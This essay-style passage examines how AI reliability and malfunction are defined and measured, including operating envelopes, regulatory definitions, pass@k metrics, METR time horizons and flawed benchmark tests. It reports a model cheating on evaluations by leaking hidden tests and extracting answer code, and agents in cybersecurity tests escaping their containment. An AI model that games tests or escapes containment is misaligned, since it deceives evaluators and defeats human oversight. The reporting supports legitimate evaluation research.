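Pan and colleagues hold that a claim about an AI system's reliability is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, an operating envelope and evidence. The operating envelope is the set of users, inputs and conditions that the claim covers, including expected changes and attacks. The evidence comes from tests before release and monitoring afterwards, and it expires when the model, the prompt or a connected tool changes.

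If the refund assistant's envelope includes having the current policy in the prompt, only the score of 97, not the score of 90, is evidence about the assistant within that envelope. Like a use plan, an envelope describes normal conditions in advance, but the person who writes it may benefit from making it narrow. A shop should check that the envelope's conditions resemble those on its own website before relying on the score.

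The item in such a claim is the whole working system. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it. The technician does the wrong thing, although no component seems to have failed when an engineer examines it alone. Their definition of failure also covers unacceptable ways of reaching a result, such as unauthorised actions and breaches of privacy.

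Pan and colleagues apply the same idea to reasoning. Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and Pan and colleagues count a right answer that follows invalid steps as a reasoning failure. For example, a customer asks whether she can still return a coat after 10 days, and the assistant says yes because it reasons that the shop allows 30 days. The shop actually allows 14 days, so the answer is right, but the same reasoning would have given a wrong answer on the twentieth day.

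For Avižienis and colleagues, this looks like an error that did not lead to a failure, since the customer received correct service. It resembles what Buda and colleagues call a justification error, such as the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow. Pan and colleagues can call the customer's case a failure because they include sound reasoning in the system's function. Calling it a failure is useful in practice because an engineer who logs the faulty step can correct it before a customer asks on the twentieth day.

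A weakness of the rule is that the model may not have reached its answer through the steps it wrote. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model may compose a fluent justification afterwards. If so, invalid steps do not show that anything went wrong in producing the answer, and they count as a failure only if the explanation itself had to be sound. Requiring a sound explanation is reasonable when a doctor reads the steps before deciding on a treatment, but less clearly so when a shop's customers see only "yes".

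Pan and colleagues also count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported and declines to answer or passes the question to a person. Such a response would earn no credit on most of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined. But an assistant that declined every question would never give a wrong answer, so the shop would have to specify how often the assistant should answer as well as how often it should be right.

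### Correct outputs that do not serve the purpose

A system can reason soundly and answer correctly without helping anyone do what they wanted. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) describes such cases using a distinction from the philosophy of technology. An artefact's effect function is the effect people want its behaviour to have, and its purpose function is the state of affairs this effect should help bring about. An electric screwdriver's effect function is to turn screws, and its purpose function might be to hang a painting. For most machine learning systems, the effect function is to predict or classify something.

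In one well-known case, a model that estimated pneumonia patients' risk of death ranked those with asthma as low-risk. These patients typically received extensive treatment, which the model did not take into account. Its rankings could have been accurate predictions of who would die under current practice, but the model was meant for triage, which requires estimating how much danger a patient would be in without that treatment. A hospital that followed the rankings might have withheld the treatment that made these patients low-risk.

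Ratti and Zuchowski describe two other ways a system can perform one function but not another. Its purpose may be misguided from the start, as with the software meant to recognise criminals by their faces, or its outputs may conflict with what experts know. One system reportedly used microbial DNA to tell tumours from normal tissue with 95–100% accuracy across 32 types of cancer. Some of the microbes it relied on came from extreme environments and had never been found in people. A later study invalidated the result, partly because human DNA had contaminated the databases of microbial DNA. Even with high scores, the classifications were of little use for understanding how cancer develops.

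This distinction differs from the one between historical and capacity accounts. A purpose function resembles a function in Cummins's sense, because it concerns a contribution to something larger, such as a hospital's ability to treat the right patients first. But people decide what the larger thing should be and which effect they want from the model. The distinction adds a second place to look for a shortfall. If the hospital's specification required only accurate predictions of death, the pneumonia model met it, and the fault was in the specification.

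### Malfunctions that must be reported

The US rule on reporting problems with medical devices, 21 CFR 803.3, defines a malfunction as a device's failure to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. The specifications include all claims on the device's label, and the intended performance is the use for which the maker labels or markets it. Including the maker's claims in the definition is close to Franssen's view that a designer's predictions have the force of a promise. Under this definition, the pneumonia model's accurate rankings would not be a malfunction if a company sold it as a predictor of deaths under current practice, but they could be if the company marketed it for triage.

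This definition can miss much of what goes wrong with AI devices. Suppose a device is labelled as reading 90% of scans correctly. A single misread scan is consistent with that label, so it is not clearly a malfunction even if it harms the patient. Someone would have to compare many readings with the correct ones to find that the device falls short of 90%, and a hospital that uses it to save time may never do that. A wrong reading also usually looks just like a right one, so users get no warning. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure without such a warning unsignalled.

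The number of reports is also a poor guide to how often devices fail. Forty reports about one device and four about another could reflect a difference in reliability, in the number of patients, or in how carefully hospitals check the results. Pan and colleagues make the same point about registries of AI incidents, which rarely record how much people used each system. They therefore use incident reports to classify causes and do not calculate rates from them.

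The European Union's AI Act uses the word "malfunctioning" in Article 3(49), which defines a serious incident, but does not define the word itself. A serious incident is an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of several harms:

- someone's death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
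- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The missing definition may matter less than it seems, because an "incident" that leads to one of these harms counts as serious even without a malfunction. An employer's screening system might reject qualified applicants because of their ethnic origin while doing exactly what its designer intended. It would not be malfunctioning under a definition based on intention, but it could still be involved in a serious incident. The refund assistant, on the other hand, could misinform thousands of customers about coats without causing any of the listed harms.

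Elsewhere the Act combines capacity and intention, as the IEC does. It defines an AI system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, and it defines that purpose by the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A natural reading of "malfunctioning" would therefore be a shortfall in that ability, though a court could read it more broadly.

### Loss of control as a malfunction

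The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "malfunctions" even more broadly, to include loss of human control. An interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), already grouped loss of control with bias and products that do not work as they should.

These systems fall short of different requirements. A product that gives wrong answers lacks an ability its buyer paid for. A biased product may be as accurate as specified and still treat some people worse than they are entitled to expect. Loss of control may involve no lack of ability. Pan and colleagues mention cybersecurity tests in which AI agents defeated the measures meant to contain them, or used an available network connection to affect real systems. An agent that escapes this way has shown more skill than its testers planned for. If its training rewarded whatever got the task done,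 it may also have been doing what it was trained to do.

It is still reasonable to call the escape a failure, because the required function includes what the agent must not do. Pan and colleagues regard such incidents as reliability failures because the agents operated outside the conditions specified for the test. But escapes need a different remedy from wrong answers. Making a model more capable may well reduce its factual errors, but it may also help an agent find more ways to escape. Pan and colleagues therefore recommend a separate mechanism, which the agent cannot disable, to check each action against what the task allows.

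## How evaluators decide that a run has failed

Engineering definitions of failure refer to a requirement but don't specify it, so people who test AI models have to do so when they write their scoring rules. They decide how many attempts a model gets, what software it works with, and how to treat a run that reaches the right result by breaking the rules. These choices can greatly change the same model's score.

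### One success in four, or four in four

Suppose the shop lets an AI agent, a system that takes actions as well as answering questions, process returns by itself. It handles a certain kind of return correctly in 80% of runs, and the runs are independent. Evaluators use two measures to summarise repeated runs. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. For four runs,

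pass@4 = 1 − 0.2⁴ ≈ 0.998

pass^4 = 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

Pass@k measures whether the agent can do a task, and pass^k measures whether people can rely on it to do so. The gap between them widens with more runs, and over twenty runs pass@k is practically 1 while pass^k is about 0.01.

The shop should care about pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed, because each run serves a different customer and a success with one doesn't make up for a failure with another. Pass^k resembles the engineer's reliability function R(t), but counts runs instead of hours. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, suits a programmer who can use automatic tests to find a run that worked. Both figures describe capacities of the same agent, and which one is the standard depends only on the user's needs.

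Pass@k can also detect abilities that are far too weak to rely on. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* describes a model that scored 0.05% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, with one attempt at each problem and 6.67% with 128. Training on examples chosen to match its weaknesses raised the 128-attempt score to 26.67%. This is real progress for someone studying how training works, but a student who wanted correct answers on the first attempt would need a different measure to know whether the model had become more useful to her.

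### Whether reliability has kept up with accuracy

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps. They also used 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and left out the rest because other researchers had found errors in them. They ran each task five times under ordinary conditions, and also tested the agents with reworded instructions, simulated tool failures and altered data formats.

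Their twelve metrics fall under four headings:

| Heading | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency (four metrics) | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness (three) | How much accuracy survives tool failures, changed formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability (three) | How well the agent's stated confidence matches its success |
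| Safety (two) | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breaches are |

The overall score averages only the first three headings. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average could hide the catastrophes of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes one the other 1%.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Outcomes still varied from run to run, and agents tended to choose the same kinds of action but in different orders. Most agents handled tool failures well, but some did noticeably worse when a user reworded a request. Newer models estimated their overall success rate better than older ones, but on GAIA they were not noticeably better at identifying which of their answers were wrong.

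This is good evidence that accuracy and reliability can diverge, but weaker evidence about agents in general. Two benchmarks cover few of the jobs people give agents, and Rabanser and colleagues used only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each. They also set most models to choose words with as little randomness as possible, so agents with more typical settings may be less consistent than these results suggest.

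The results also depend on the answer key, and errors in it affect even measures that don't seem to be about success, such as predictability. Rabanser and colleagues found that nearly every agent looked more predictable on the 26 sound airline tasks than on the full set of 50. If the key wrongly marks a solved task as failed, an agent that was confident in its solution looks overconfident.

A correct outcome can also hide a failure. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, an airline's agent changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller has volunteered a booking reference. The caller is the account holder, so no harm results. The run succeeds if evaluators check only the final booking, but fails if they check whether the agent followed the airline's policy. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that "failure" is still ambiguous for agents, and they offer their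 metrics as working measures, not as a new definition of reliability.

### Judging a system by its own performance

Two of the formulas show what happens when the standard comes from the system itself. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

The formula comes from the variance of the outcomes, p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². An agent's score is the average over all tasks. Here are three invented agents:

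| Agent | Accuracy | Pass@4 | Pass^4 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in 80% of runs on every task | 0.80 | 0.998 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Always succeeds on 80% of tasks and never on the rest | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Always fails | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An agent that always fails gets a perfect consistency score. Swapping successes and failures would leave any agent's score unchanged, so the formula measures whether outcomes repeat, regardless of which outcome was wanted. Rabanser and colleagues found that some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder questions, probably because they failed those questions every time.

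Five runs per task also make agents look more consistent than they are. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0, but it averages 0.2 because five runs can't split evenly and sometimes all have the same outcome by chance.

Prompt robustness compares an agent's accuracy on reworded instructions with its accuracy on the original ones:

accuracy on reworded instructions ÷ accuracy on original instructions, up to a maximum of 1

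An agent whose accuracy falls from 90% to 81% when the instructions are reworded scores 0.9. An agent with 40% accuracy on both wordings scores 1, although it is right less than half as often as the first agent.

Both formulas are meant to separate reliability from ability, which helps with diagnosis. The first two agents in the table have the same accuracy, but a shop could manage the second much more easily, because it could find out which returns that agent always gets wrong and send those to a person. With the first agent, any return might go wrong on any day. A measure that rose automatically with accuracy would not reveal this difference.

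The formulas are also unsuitable as standards for malfunction because they compare an agent with itself. Suppose an update lowers the first agent's accuracy on the original wording from 90% to 81% and leaves its accuracy on reworded instructions at 81%. Its robustness rises from 0.9 to 1, even though the agent has only got worse. A standard has to allow for the possibility that a system's usual performance is bad. Floridi and colleagues at least compare an item with what one justifiably expects of its type.

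Averaging the metrics does not remove the problem. An agent that failed every task and always reported zero confidence would get perfect scores for predictability and outcome consistency. Its robustness would be undefined, since the formula would divide zero by zero. Rabanser and colleagues don't recommend using the metrics this way. They regard high reliability as necessary but not sufficient for deployment, and advise users to look at the individual metrics that matter to them. They also accept that consistency is sometimes undesirable, for example when people use an agent for brainstorming.

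The level of reliability required also depends on who checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant for a programmer who reviews its code, but unacceptable if it works alone.

### Runs that cheat

METR summarises a model's ability at software work as a time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes 50% of the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains how METR estimated this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

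The 50% threshold is the evaluator's choice, and nothing about the model makes it more correct than 80%. Suppose a model's odds of success halve whenever tasks become twice as long. The odds are 1 to 1 at a 50% success rate and 4 to 1 at 80%, so the tasks it completes 80% of the time are a quarter as long as those it completes half the time. A model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% would have a 3-hour horizon at 80%. A 50% success rate may be enough for someone who checks the model's work and discards what is bad, but someone who intends to use a payroll program from the model without checking it would want far more than 80%.

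For GPT-5.6 Sol, the treatment of cheating mattered even more. METR (2026) defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, and calculated the horizon in three ways:

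| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

An invented example shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times. It passes five times by cheating, and without cheating it passes twice and fails three times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% (2 of 5) if the evaluator discards the cheating runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Only the last rate is above 50%, so the task is within the model's horizon only if cheating counts as success.

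METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure. The rule is based on intention, since a model that cheats has gone outside the limits within which the task's writers wanted a solution. It is only as clear as those limits, and METR notes that the wording of the instructions may affect how often a model cheats.

Discarding the runs fits a capacity standard better. On Harding and Sharadin's analysis, a model that steals the answer is not trying to do the task, so the run is no evidence that the model couldn't have done it. But if a model cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining runs will make it look more capable than it is. In this case, discarding runs also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

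Evaluators who count the runs as successes accept whatever the scoring software accepted. A historical account might support them if training had rewarded passing tests by any means, as in the earlier example of reward hacking. METR's results show that the model cheated but not why it was disposed to cheat, so they can't establish that training had done so. If evaluators instead want to measure how good the model is at finding weaknesses in software, the exploits are successes on any account.

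METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That seems right, since 270 hours is many times longer than the longest tasks in the test. The 11.3-hour figure is the most useful for someone who wants work done within the rules, though it doesn't separate tasks the model couldn't do from tasks on which it cheated.

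### One model in two harnesses

METR's estimates depended on how it counted the cheating runs. A score can also depend on the test conditions. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. A harness, the software between the model and the game, passes on each move and controls what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

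With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its private reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long histories instead of letting them overflow. The scores also depend on a setting for how much reasoning the model does:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
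| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort made a large difference when the model didn't keep its reasoning, and little otherwise. Both columns accurately show what Astra can do under different conditions. A capacity account is therefore consistent with all twelve figures, but it doesn't determine which conditions are normal.

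In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. With two settings enabled to correct these problems, the model scored 38.3%. OpenAI argued that evaluators should keep these settings on because it trains its models with them and uses them in its products.

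The first half of this argument is historical, because it takes the conditions of training as the normal ones, much as Millikan does with the conditions in which a mouse's ancestors survived. The second half appeals to a use plan, since customers will normally use the model with the settings on. OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but its argument is strong for anyone who wants to predict how its products will perform. The comparison with people also supports the argument, because human players remember what they were thinking a move ago.

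ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness because it wants to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and because it believes that a future AI with general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. Neither side is mistaken about what the model can do. ARC Prize now publishes both results and labels each with its conditions, which is sensible as long as people read the labels. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, although only the second figure came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

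Scoring involves another choice of standard. ARC Prize compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with the median among the human players who completed that level, so a model can complete a level and still lose marks for taking too many actions. Leaving out the players who gave up makes the standard stricter. Rubner's account likewise bases what is typical only on the items that contribute. People can solve every game, yet OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public ones. With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels.

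### Tests that reject correct solutions

Sometimes a test doesn't measure what its designers wanted. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems taken from real repairs to open-source programs. A model receives the program and a description of the problem, and has to write a repair. The benchmark counts the repair as correct only if it passes two sets of automatic tests, which the model cannot see. One set checks that the problem is gone, and the other checks that nothing else has broken.

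For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), experienced engineers reviewed 138 of the problems, all of which OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded particular details of implementation. One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned, so a working repair that used any other name failed.
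- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description hadn't asked for. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a repair that had dealt with three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that had already given a strong model trouble, though The Decoder reported it as a share of the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, about 16% of the benchmark's 500. That is still enough to matter, because OpenAI says the best score rose by only six percentage points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

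The standard in these tests comes from the tests' own history, not the model's. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that programmers wrote such tests to check one specific change, often after long discussions with colleagues. The tests may have served that purpose well. Evaluators gave them a new function by using them to mark other people's repairs, much as someone gives a plate a new function by putting it under a flowerpot.

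OpenAI's reviewers judged the tests by a different intention, the one a reader could find in the task description. By that standard, a repair succeeds if it does everything the description asks, whatever its functions are called. Capacity also matters, because OpenAI wants a failed task on the benchmark to reflect a real limitation of the model. When the tests reject a correct repair, the failure is spurious, since the model has shown that it can do what the description asked.

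The model's training history also affected the results. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an "edit_only" parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included information about the parameter from the program's release notes. Training explains why the model passed, but the pass is not good evidence of programming ability, because a model that had not been trained on the notes might have written an equally good repair and failed.

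OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Some of these tasks had the opposite flaw, with tests so incomplete that a partial repair could pass. The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% are broken, even a model that passed all the sound tasks must have passed about a third of the broken ones to reach that score. A high score on such a benchmark may therefore partly reflect incomplete tests, lucky guesses or solutions the model saw in training.

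An answer that the marking software rejects may be defective even if it contains the right solution. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* describes a model whose score on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, fell by almost half after further training. The model often gave the correct answer and then kept writing. The developers found that the further training had given it no feedback on when to stop. Once they corrected that, without changing the training data, the score rose from 25.14 to 66.44, higher than before the further training.

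The model had solved many of the problems for which its answers were rejected, so those answers were not failures by a capacity standard for reasoning. They were still failures by the standard of what its developers intended, since a reader wants an answer that ends. The latest stage of training had selected neither for stopping nor for continuing, so on a historical account any function of stopping would have to come from an earlier stage.
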